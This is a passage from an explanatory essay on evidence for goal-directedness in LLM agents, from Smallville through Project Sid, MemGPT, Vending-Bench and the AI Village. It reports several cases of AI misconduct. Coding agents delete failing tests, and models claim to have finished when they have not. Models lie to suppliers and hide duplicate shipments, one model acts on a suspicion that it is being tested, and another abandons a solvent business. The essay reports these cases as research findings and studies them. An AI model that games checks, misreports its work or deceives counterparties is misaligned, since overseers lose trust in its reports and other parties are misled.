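| Intentional stance | Wanting a party no longer helps predict what she does | Observers expect her to move the party, or cancel it and tell her guests |
| Causal test | This gives no verdict by itself, because her actions have the same effects as before | She passes if she stops sending people to the café because a party there is no longer possible |

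Park and colleagues neither removed the seed nor shut the café. Removing the seed would test steering. Shutting the café would also test resilience, and perhaps closure if Isabella decided to call the party off.

The timing of the deletion would matter. If the researchers waited until the night of February 13, Isabella's conversations about the party and her afternoon of decorating would still be in her memory, and the party might go ahead anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could still say that several sentences now stored the desire.

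Neither experiment could easily refute the role-play view. On that view, the model would be playing a determined host if Isabella moved the party, and playing her badly if she kept sending guests to a locked café. The other views make more definite predictions about what an agent with a purpose would do.

### Does a memory make an agent?

Memory is the main thing Smallville added to the language model, so it matters whether remembering things from one day to the next is a mark of agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil include memory in their definition of agency. They hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on its accessible history, its adaptable repertoire of behaviour and its environment, and change all three in turn. Klaus fits part of this description. A conversation with Maria became part of his history and affected where he went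 the next day, which gave him new experiences to remember. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think the architecture matters, because they doubt that a language model alone has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

Skeptics argue that the agents don't want anything, because the model itself stores no memories. If the software put Maria's memories into the next prompt instead of Klaus's, the same model would carry on as Maria. A calendar can also store an appointment for months and ring at the right time, and nobody thinks the calendar wants anything. On this view, the memory stream is a more elaborate calendar, and it seems like a mind because the model describes its contents in a personal way.

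Unlike a calendar, which rings even if the dentist has closed, a character with a memory might respond to the closure by looking for another dentist. But a person with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea, so lasting memory seems necessary for keeping a goal over time but not for wanting something now. Memory alone is therefore weak evidence of agency, and what the agent does with a remembered goal when circumstances change is better evidence.

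### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have recently tried to measure how strongly language models pursue a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate this from ability, since a weak model can do its best and fail while a strong one succeeds without trying very hard. They compare a model's score on a task with the score it should get if it fully used its abilities, which they estimate from smaller tasks:

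goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Suppose stacking two random blocks gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model's measuring skills should let it reach 18. If the model averages 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A score of 1 means that it uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

They tested eight models, including a later version of the one behind Smallville, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The models could measure blocks as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Two of its readings were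 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, a difference far smaller than the typical error.

No model was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Both did very well on a building task in which the software replaced 20% of actions with random ones and added distracting Wikipedia text 20% of the time, which is some evidence of resilience. In a related test, a tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that persisted were mostly those with high scores elsewhere. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to its full ability.

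These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they worked without Smallville's kind of memory on tasks of at most roughly a hundred steps. The goal stayed in the conversation the whole time, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would carry it over once it was gone. The researchers measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model with a trained tendency to finish quickly might stop taking measurements because it was pursuing that tendency instead.

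Models' preferences also seem uneven. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The two matched better in some conditions than others, and only for certain models. In a second experiment, the models' responses were generally inconsistent when the researchers changed the set-up.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, happened to test something close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's prediction about keys. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, navigate a maze to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Another maze had two equally short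 routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would do so in about half. So the model was mostly guided by its written goal, but it was still drawn to keys it had no use for.

The researchers also tried to find out whether the model's mistakes came from a weak goal or a wrong belief. They trained a second program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map of the maze.

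Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain behaviour in the same way, by what an agent wants and believes. But Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by editing its activity across all layers at once, so they haven't yet shown that the reconstructed map causes those moves. Such a test is easier to run in Smallville, because a researcher can delete a sentence from Isabella's memory and see what she does.

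## 2023 to 2024: cheaper copies and larger towns

Deleting one sentence from Isabella's memory is easy, but measuring the effect would take many expensive runs of the town. During 2023 and 2024, several groups rebuilt the town to be cheaper, larger or easier to modify. Most were building game characters or social simulations rather than studying purpose, but some of their experiments are relevant to it.

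### A town for anyone to edit

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) released AI Town, an open-source version of Smallville, in 2023. *Why a16z Built a Town for AI People*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents it as an implementation of the Stanford paper. The project's page, *AI Town*, calls it a "deployable starter kit" for people who want to build their own town. Macartney, in *AI Town v2*, reports more than 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, and clones such as Cat Town.

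The characters remember much less than Isabella did. According to *Architecture*, the project's design document, the language model summarises each conversation when it ends, and the software stores the summary with its embedding. Before a character talks to Danny, for example, the software searches with the question "What you think about Danny?" and adds the three most similar memories to the prompt. Simple rules handle some other behaviour, such as waiting until two characters are close enough to talk.

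AI Town also handles plans differently from Smallville, where the model wrote a new timetable every morning. Vakil explains in *Building AI Town's Backend* that a plan in AI Town is a sentence the developer types in, such as "You want to find love." Conversation prompts include the character's goals, so the plan can't be forgotten between conversations, and its persistence isn't evidence of carry-over. It does affect what characters talk about. Vakil added a line to the description of a character called Alex, saying it was very important to him to convince others that *Wall-E* is the greatest film ever made, and within a few minutes Alex was promoting it to his neighbours.

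Nobody involved reports a formal evaluation. Macartney mentions that the team planted rumours for fun and saw them turn up in later conversations. By default, the simulation pauses when the viewer's window has been idle for five minutes. This limits running costs but makes it poorly suited to studying goals that last for days.

### Hunger, moods and a game master

In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) objected that people don't follow a morning plan precisely, because they get hungry, tired or angry and change their minds. They kept Smallville's daily plan but added meters like those in The Sims. Each agent has a level from 0 to 10 for fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy, one of seven emotions, and a score for how close it feels to each other agent. When a need falls to 3 or below, or the emotion is anything but neutral, the software describes this to the model in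 words ("very hungry") and prompts it to decide whether to change the rest of the day's plan.

To test the meters, Wang and colleagues set one need to zero at the start of a simulated day and compared how long agents spent on it with how long they spent on a normal day. They used eight characters, including John and Eddy Lin and several from the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. On average, agents who started out unwell spent 156% more time looking after their health. Exhausted agents spent 56% more time resting, and starving agents spent 35% more time eating. Lonely agents spent only 12% more time socializing, and bored agents spent 9% less time on fun. Results varied a lot between individuals. Rachel from *Friends*, for example, spent 45% less time eating when she started the day starving.

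Park and colleagues didn't run a comparison like this in Smallville. But hunger is an immediate need, and the software tracked it for the agent. A better measure of purpose would have been how often agents returned to their original plan after eating, which the experiment didn't measure.

Google DeepMind's Concordia addresses another weakness of Smallville, whose physical world hardly ever got in anyone's way. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, borrowed a solution from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. An agent only describes what it is trying to do. A "game master", a separate program that also uses a language model, then determines what happens:

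action ~ p( · | the agent's current state)

event ~ p( · | the state of the world, action)

Here p is the language model, and "~" means the software samples a sentence from it. The game master also tracks quantities that matter to the experiment, such as money or votes, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. If an agent tries to spend more than it has, the game master can tell it that the payment failed.

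In Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues kept Smallville's way of storing and retrieving memories, but replaced its fixed routines with components that users choose and combine. Their example identity component covers the same three topics as Smallville's character summary. Concordia also gives a goal a definite place, which Smallville didn't. The goal can have its own component, which a planning component can use when something makes the current plan impossible. But a goal that appears in every prompt again persists because the scaffold puts it there.

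The paper introduces Concordia, a library for building simulations, and gives advice on validating them, above all by comparing their predictions with new data about real people. It doesn't measure whether agents keep their goals, but a researcher could use Concordia to test this, for example by closing Isabella's café on February 13 and having the game master stop her from entering.

### Bringing down the cost

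Two other groups concentrated on money. Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023), in *Lyfe Agents*, wanted characters that could talk with human players in real time, and they got the cost down to $0.50 per agent per hour. They put Smallville's at $25, starting from a guess that the whole run cost $2,000 and that characters were awake for 16 hours a day:

$2,000 / (25 agents × 2 days × 16 hours) = $2.50 per agent per game hour

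They then assumed that a live game would run ten times faster than real life, which gives $25 per agent per real hour. At the speed Park and colleagues give for their game, roughly one game minute per second, the figure would be $150. But the actual simulation was much slower and took several days. If it took three, the researchers spent only about $1.10 per agent per real hour. The fifty-fold saving is therefore relative to a hypothetical live version of Smallville.

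Most of the saving came from calling the language model less often. A Lyfe agent chooses a general activity, such as talking, and continues until a simple rule ends it, for example because the conversation has become repetitive. This also made the agents switch activities less often. Their conversations lasted 70 seconds on average, compared with 24 seconds when the model chose a new activity at every step.

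Smallville's memory stream kept everything, but the Lyfe software deletes old memories that closely resemble new ones and merges related ones into summaries. It also keeps a short running account of recent events, which the model rewrites in light of the agent's goal. Kaiya and colleagues observed that agents without this account often forgot what they were doing.

Their main test was a murder mystery. Francesco, who owns a sushi restaurant, has killed a business rival, and a ramen chef saw him leave the hotel with a bloody knife. The researchers gave every character a goal. The chef wants to tell people what he saw, and Francesco wants to get away with it. After 15 minutes of conversation among nine agents, the police officer named Francesco as the main suspect more than 60% of the time. Removing either the running account or the new memory system made the officer do much worse. Unlike Park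 and colleagues, they ran the altered agents through the scenario, so the results reflect both how the agents gathered information and how they answered questions afterwards.

The running account of Marta, the hotel manager, shows the strength and the weakness of this design. The model rewrote it 35 times over one simulation, and the final version still described finding the truth as her priority. But it also referred to "our fight" with Richard, the postman, when the fight in her original memories was between Richard and the victim. It isn't surprising that the goal lasted better than the facts, since the software supplied the goal again for every rewrite.

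In another scenario, two students wanted to start an anime club and a soccer club, and six others had to decide which to join. In interviews afterwards, the founders chose their own clubs 78% and 89% of the time, while Fatima, a music lover who had no interest in either, chose the anime club 56% of the time, apparently because her best friend liked it. Having a written goal seems to have made the founders somewhat less prone to the agreeableness that led Isabella to become interested in literature.

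The agents did badly when they had to combine several facts to succeed. In one scenario, Marta had a pain that only the doctor could identify, and a third character grew the plant that would cure it but didn't know its use. The grower worked out in only two of seven runs that she could help Marta, and in both of those runs she failed to give the right answer in at least one of the three interviews.

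### The same town, over and over

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese technology company Tencent, kept much more of the original in *Affordable Generative Agents*. They used Smallville's own code and model, so their comparison is easier to interpret. They counted tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for language models. Over two game days, their version used 31.1% as many tokens as the original in a town of three characters, and 42.7% as many in the full town of 25. At 42.7%, a $2,000 run would still cost about $850.

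Yu and colleagues saved tokens in two ways. When a character's new plan, such as brushing his teeth, closely resembles an old one (a cosine similarity above 0.97) and the objects involved are in the same state as before, the software replays the old actions without calling the model. For conversations, the software condenses about 2,000 tokens of retrieved memories into about 100, and adds a few words on how the speakers know and feel about each other. They didn't reduce the tokens used for reflections and reactions, so the saving is smaller in a crowded town, where characters meet often. They also measured the saving after earlier runs had stored routines to reuse, so a first run would save less.

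Cheaper runs let researchers repeat the Smallville simulation, and news spread differently each time. Between 12 and 17 characters heard about Isabella's party, compared with 13 in the original single run. Between 4 and 12 heard that Sam was running for mayor, compared with 8 in the original. These ranges show how much of Smallville's result could have been luck, though they don't cover how many characters went to the party.

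Yu and colleagues also counted the different types of activity across repeated runs of the three-character town, and found that after many runs the agents stopped producing new ones. Maria and Klaus kept having lunch at the café and discussing their studies, and Isabella kept inviting them to her party. The random choice of words changed how the model described the day more than what happened in it. This suggests that the characters' descriptions and surroundings largely determine what they do. It doesn't show that a single long run would become repetitive, because the finding comes from many separate runs of one town.

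As a remedy, the researchers inserted random memories into the prompts, a technique they called mind wandering. One of Isabella's random memories was that the toilet was idle, and the model then had her plan to clean it before her party guests arrived. This is a good example of steering, though only an anecdote.

### Project Sid and the modules of PIANO

The largest of these experiments came from Altera, a company whose team included several people who had worked on Lyfe Agents. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put groups ranging from a handful of agents to more than 1,000 into Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. Minecraft's rules are much stricter than Smallville's. To mine diamonds, an agent has to find iron, smelt it and make an iron pickaxe; it isn't enough for a language model to write that the agent mined them.

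Such a world exposes mistakes that would pass unnoticed in a café. In one example from Ahn and colleagues, someone asks an agent what it is eating. The agent answers "a bagel" although it has no food, the answer enters its memory, and it stops looking for something to eat. In another example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The part of her software that handles speech produces "Sure thing!", but the part that handles actions sends her exploring, and Bob tries to mine with a tool he never received.

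Their design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), deals with this by separating fast processes from slow ones and coordinating them. Ten modules run at the same time, including memory, speech, goal generation, social awareness and skill execution, and all read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. A module called the cognitive controller receives a selection of this information, makes one high-level decision, and sends it to the others, so that what Abby says depends on what she is about to do. Another module, action awareness, compares the expected result of each action with the actual result, a check that Smallville lacked.

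In a first test, 25 agents started far apart with no items and were given the goal of exploring and gathering them. They collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in 30 minutes, and fewer without action awareness. The result was partly due to GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time, because older models couldn't reach this level with the same software. When 49 agents played for four hours, their combined total levelled off at about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items.

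The longest social run put 50 agents with different personalities together for 12 Minecraft days, which is just over four hours of real time. The researchers tested whether agents came to like those with likeable personalities. For each extra point of likeability in an agent's description, the others' opinion of it was 0.37 points higher. Without the social modules, the difference was 0.16. So the agents' impressions of each other built up over time, but the experiment didn't follow any particular goal through the 12 days.

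### Farmers, taxpayers and Pastafarians

For an experiment on specialised roles, Ahn and colleagues placed 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes. Every agent had the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the model generated a more specific goal for each agent, taking into account what the others were doing. GPT-4o then read these goals in groups of five and gave each agent a role.

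The agents became farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and mostly stayed in those roles. Their actions matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds, guards crafted fences, and artists kept picking flowers. Without the social awareness module, the agents had similar roles and kept changing them.

The prompt makes the persistence less impressive. Each time, it restated the village's goal and the agent's current subgoal, and included an instruction to keep the subgoal unless it had been accomplished. It also ruled out becoming a builder. The instruction may not fully explain the persistence, since roles still drifted without social awareness, but the agents didn't have to remember what they were doing. One of the paper's examples of a persistent role is a farmer with five nearly identical goals in a row, which at that rate cover less than a minute.

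The researchers got a more informative comparison by changing the village's goal. They asked for a military society in some runs and an artistic one in others, and left everything else the same. Only the military villages had scouts and strategists, and only the artistic ones had curators and collectors. This is good evidence that the supplied goal changed the agents' subgoals, although an agent that has just read "military society" could easily produce a goal that sounds like a strategist's.

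In the experiment on rules, 25 agents lived under a written constitution that required them to deposit 20% of their possessions in a community chest at a signal every two minutes. Three more agents tried to influence opinion, and another turned suggestions it collected into amendments. The 25 voted on these halfway through the 20-minute experiment. The researchers had written the influencers' opinions in advance. One influencer who opposed the tax, for example, thought that 20% was "incredibly high" and that 5 to 10% would be better.

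Before the vote, the agents paid about 20% in tax, although no police enforced it. In one run with opponents of the tax lobbying, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers left the constitution unchanged despite the amendments, payments stayed the same, so they depended on the text of the law, not on the lobbying. When the agents ran without their social, goal-setting and reality-checking modules, payments rose whichever side lobbied.

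The last experiment followed the spread of beliefs among 500 agents in six towns and the countryside between them, in a single run of two and a half hours. Most agents had randomly generated personalities, but the researchers made 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and wrote in their descriptions that they were determined to convert as many people as possible. The number of converts was still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

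The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert as soon as it used the word "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and no agent could lose that status, so the count could only rise. Even an agent that rejected the Spaghetti Monster by name would have counted. The count therefore measured how far the talk had spread, but showed little about what the agents believed. The researchers also tracked other themes and found that agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. The model-generated list of themes included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents relied too heavily on the same material.

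Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack "robust innate drives" such as survival and curiosity. They also tried running more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the game server, and some agents stopped responding at times.

### Whether the new towns tested purpose better

| System | Agents | Duration | Memory design | Source of goals | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 game days | Full record, reflections, daily plans | Seeds, descriptions, conversations | Believability, spread of news, party guests |
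| AI Town | Up to the user | Open-ended | Conversation summaries | One line from the developer | None |
| Humanoid Agents | 8, in three worlds | 1–2 game days | Daily plans plus meters for needs | Descriptions and needs | Time spent on each need |
| Lyfe Agents (mystery) | 3–9 | 15 minutes | Running account; merges and deletes memories | One line from the researchers | Interview answers |
| Affordable Generative Agents | 3 or 25 | 2 game days | Smallville's, plus stored routines | As in Smallville | Tokens, spread of news, interviews |
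| Concordia | Up to the user | Up to the user | Smallville's, plus chosen components | Up to the user | Up to the user |
| Project Sid: relationships | 50 | 4 hours (12 game days) | Working, short-term and long-term | Personalities | Opinions of each other |
| Project Sid: roles | 30 | 20 minutes | Same | Village goal from the researchers, subgoals from the model | Roles and actions |
| Project Sid: taxes | 29 | 20 minutes | Same | Occupations, written opinions, law | Share of possessions paid |
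| Project Sid: religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | Same | Personalities; priests told to convert | Keywords in speech |

Some of the later simulations provided evidence about steering that Smallville did not. The experiments with military and artistic villages and with the frozen constitution were controlled comparisons, repeated several times, of how agents behave under different instructions. The murder mystery and the school clubs also tested agents' goals to some extent, through false leads and persuasive friends, so they provide a little evidence about resilience, at least over a few minutes.

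None of these projects improved on Smallville's evidence for carry-over. The software in AI Town, Lyfe Agents and the village experiment kept putting the goal back into the prompt. The 12-day run was long enough to test carry-over, but it measured friendships instead. Klaus's arrival at the party is still a better example than anything the 500 agents did in Minecraft. The evidence for closure did not improve either. The village prompt relied on the model to recognise when a subgoal was complete, and nobody checked how often it was right.

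## 2023 to 2026: memory in single agents that run for days

While some groups enlarged the town, others gave memories to single agents that write code, play games or run a business. Like Smallville's agents, these agents keep text outside the model, look it up later and write down general lessons. Some simulated towns borrowed directly from Smallville, with Yu and colleagues reusing its code and Concordia keeping Smallville's way of storing and retrieving memories. But the papers describing three prominent single-agent memory designs from 2023 mention Smallville only as other work in the field.

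### Written lessons, stored skills and paged text

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before the Smallville paper, described an agent that learns from failure by writing notes to itself. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a simple rule, a test or another call to a language model) checks whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what it should have done differently. The software adds this lesson to the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping only the last one to three lessons.

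The researchers tested this on 134 household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent completed 130 of them over about a dozen attempts, while an agent that simply started again after each failure stopped improving after six or seven. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, written lessons raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent only its previous attempt.

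Reflexion's lessons are about what to do next, which makes them more useful for reaching a goal than Smallville's reflections, which mostly describe what people are like. However, the software gives the agent the task again at every attempt, so only the lesson carries over from one attempt to the next. Shinn and colleagues credit Brooks and colleagues with the idea for Reflexion's memory, and a later version of the paper lists Smallville's characters among several examples of language-model agents.

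*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored programs instead of sentences. Its agent played Minecraft with the standing goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 proposed each task based on the agent's situation and the tasks it had completed or failed, then wrote a program to carry it out. The software ran the program and returned any errors. GPT-4 then checked, using a separate prompt, whether the task was complete. If it was, the software saved the program in a library. For each new task, the software compared embeddings to retrieve the five most relevant programs.

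The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, and assigning tasks in random order cut it by 93%. Without the library, progress levelled off in the later stages. The agent got much further when the critic checked whether it had finished, which is good evidence about closure. The critic also made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

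Voyager's retrieval resembles the relevance part of Smallville's score. But Wang, Xie and colleagues mention Smallville only to contrast it with Voyager, because Smallville had no skill library and its agents' actions weren't executable.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a technique from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer has by moving data between fast memory and disk. The model's context window serves as the fast memory. The prompt contains fixed instructions, a "working context" of limited size that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the software warns the model, which can then save important information to the working context or an external database. When the window is full, the software removes about half of the queue and has the model write a new summary from the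 old summary and the removed messages. The full messages stay in a log that the model can search.

This is an early version of consolidation, the step in which an agent rewrites its recent experience into shorter notes before its context is cleared. In MemGPT, the model also selects what to look up, whereas in Smallville a fixed formula selected the memories for each prompt.

To test the design, Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 about details of earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary, and 92.5% when it could search the full log through MemGPT. The summaries had evidently left out much of the detail. As in the Smallville interviews, though, each question identified the information to look for.

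*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper that compares AI systems with the parts of a computer, reports that MemGPT later became the Letta platform. It also describes HiAgent, a 2025 design that groups an agent's memories by subgoal. Smallville did not link memories to the goals they served.

### Agents that edit their own plans

By 2026, companies were selling agents that could work for hours or days. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's survey of these products, summarises what their makers have published. The basic problem, which Park and colleagues also faced, is that a new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift.

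The simplest solution is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. It picks the next unfinished task from a list, puts the task and any saved notes into a prompt, and runs the agent. Then it tests the result, adds a line to a progress file, updates the list and starts again.

In Anthropic's version for software projects, an agent first expands the user's request into a list of features. In each later session, an agent works on one feature, runs tests and leaves a progress note for the next session. For scientific projects, the agent keeps a plan in one file, which it edits as it learns, and lab notes in another. Anthropic's hosted service also records every thought, action and observation in an append-only log, so a new process can resume the work after a crash.

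Summaries weren't enough for Anthropic's longest jobs, so the software ends the session and builds a new one from a structured handoff file. Google's Memory Bank instead consolidates memories by selecting them from past sessions, linking them to a particular user, and making them searchable in later sessions.

| Design | Log | How memories reach the prompt | Reflection | Plan | What gets rewritten |
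|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Everything, append-only | Score for recency, importance and relevance | Yes | Daily timetable | Plan |
| Reflexion | None between attempts | Always included | After a failure | None | Nothing |
| Voyager | Finished and failed tasks | Similarity search for programs | Critic's feedback | Next task | Programs, until they work |
| MemGPT | All messages | The model searches for them | Running summary | None | Working context, summary |
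| Ralph loop | Progress file | The script loads the files | None | Task list | Task list |
| Anthropic, scientific projects | Lab notes | The agent works from its files | None | Plan file | Plan file |
| Anthropic, hosted service | All events, append-only | Restored from the log | None described | None described | None described |
| Google Memory Bank | Session history | Search | Selected memories | None described | None described |

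Like Smallville, MemGPT and Anthropic's hosted service keep a complete log, but none of the later designs uses Smallville's three-part score. Osmani compares the products to server processes and distributed systems, whose programmers had long used logs and checkpoints. Smallville and these products probably resemble each other because their builders faced the same problem.

Unlike Isabella, whose memory stream kept every entry, an agent that can edit its own plan can cross off finished tasks, which helps it treat them as done, but it can also weaken the goal. Coding agents often delete failing tests so that the remaining tests pass, so Anthropic's instructions call removing or editing tests "unacceptable". Models also tend to answer yes when asked whether they have finished. Some products therefore use a separate judge, and others send the agent back to work and ask again.

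Goals can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Osmani describes how an agent summarises the original goal, then summarises the summary, until the goal no longer matches what the user wanted. The survey gives no figures for how often this happens. It is plausible because a summary lost so many facts in the MemGPT experiment. But a goal may survive better than a detail from an old conversation, because a model is more likely to treat it as important.

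### A year of selling snacks

According to Anthropic, Andon Labs developed a simulated vending business to find out whether models can work for days or weeks without human help. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and the agent received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also write to a scratchpad and two databases, one searchable by embedding. The paper doesn't cite Smallville.

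Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person, who tried it once for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

Most failures began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. Checking again later would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had collapsed, announced its closure and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The software kept sending it a message to continue its mission, and the model replied that there was no longer any business to run.

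A rater might well find those emails believable, since a panicking shopkeeper could write something similar. But the business had enough money in its account to carry on. The agent failed on resilience, because a delay of a few hours derailed it, and on closure, because it abandoned a goal it could still have reached. It did so while the software was restating the goal, so putting a goal in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it.

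In another run, Sonnet blamed its poor sales on the vending machine's location and began looking into permits and other business models. The real problem was that it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine. This is a small case of goal drift, in which each step sounded like business but did nothing to solve that problem.

Sonnet also wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read one back. The most recent summaries stayed in its history for a while, so writing them may still have helped, but an agent that takes many notes doesn't necessarily use them.

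Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because they had run out of memory. On average, Sonnet's 30,000-token memory was full after 51 days, but its sales continued until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, so they concluded that full memory didn't explain the breakdowns.

That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its memory. Without it, the correlation for the other eight rises to about 0.81. This doesn't prove the opposite, because an agent that does little each day will tend both to stop selling later and to fill its memory later. The better evidence for their conclusion is that the failures typically began with a misread delivery date, and that Sonnet kept selling for weeks with a full memory. GPT-4o mini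 also did worse when given more of its history.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average bank balance of $15,515. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, so the collapses of early 2025 didn't reflect a permanent limit of such agents.

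Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, claimed that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than the prices it had really paid. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which it then carried forward. Its instructions told it to make money, but it came up with this policy itself.

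Scores can also be low for reasons unrelated to persistence. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper and kept suspecting it was being tested. When a supplier went out of business, the model took this for a set-up. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, says more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

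Andon Labs has since moved on to real money with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales in total, and all were losing money. Their losses ranged from $18 for Exhibit Volume to $503 for Same Day Funeral Programs. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are weak evidence about whether the agents will stick with their businesses.

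### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

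These horizons are measured in hours of human work, so they don't show how long the model worked or remembered anything. The estimates are also rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Checkable tasks may not represent most work, either. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in practice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for one of METR's open-ended tasks, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

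Even so, a model finishing a day's worth of programming is stronger evidence of steering than Isabella's decorations were, because it could hardly produce working software by accident. It also has to get past errors, which takes some resilience, though nobody tries to draw it away to a more appealing project.

The evidence that agents can carry a task over from one day to the next is much weaker. METR's researchers choose the task and state it in the instructions, and a model that works quickly may never have to recover it from an earlier day's notes. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure what Klaus did when he acted on the previous evening's invitation. In the products that do run for days, the software usually loads the task list into each new session, so the agent doesn't have to remember it.

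A better test would let an agent take on a goal partway through its work, for instance by promising to help another agent on Thursday. The experimenters would then give it other work and clear its context each night, so the only record of the promise would be in any notes the agent had chosen to write. They would also run copies that had never made the promise and compare what both groups did on Thursday.

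## 2025 to 2026: the AI Village and goals in the real world

The AI Village comes closer to that test than a simulated vending machine does. AI Digest, a small team that makes explainers and demonstrations about AI, has run this group of AI agents in public every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, an email account and access to a group chat. The agents work towards goals such as raising money for charity or putting on an event. They have to write notes to themselves because the software regularly clears the rest of their context.

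The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. By February 2026 it had 13 agents running for four hours a day, according to a post on Mark Carrigan's blog (2026) written with one of the agents. In July the agents ran from nine to five Pacific time, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in the essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that there were 27 agents by about August. At eight hours a day, that makes 216 agent-hours daily, compared with 8 at the start.

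### Where the idea came from

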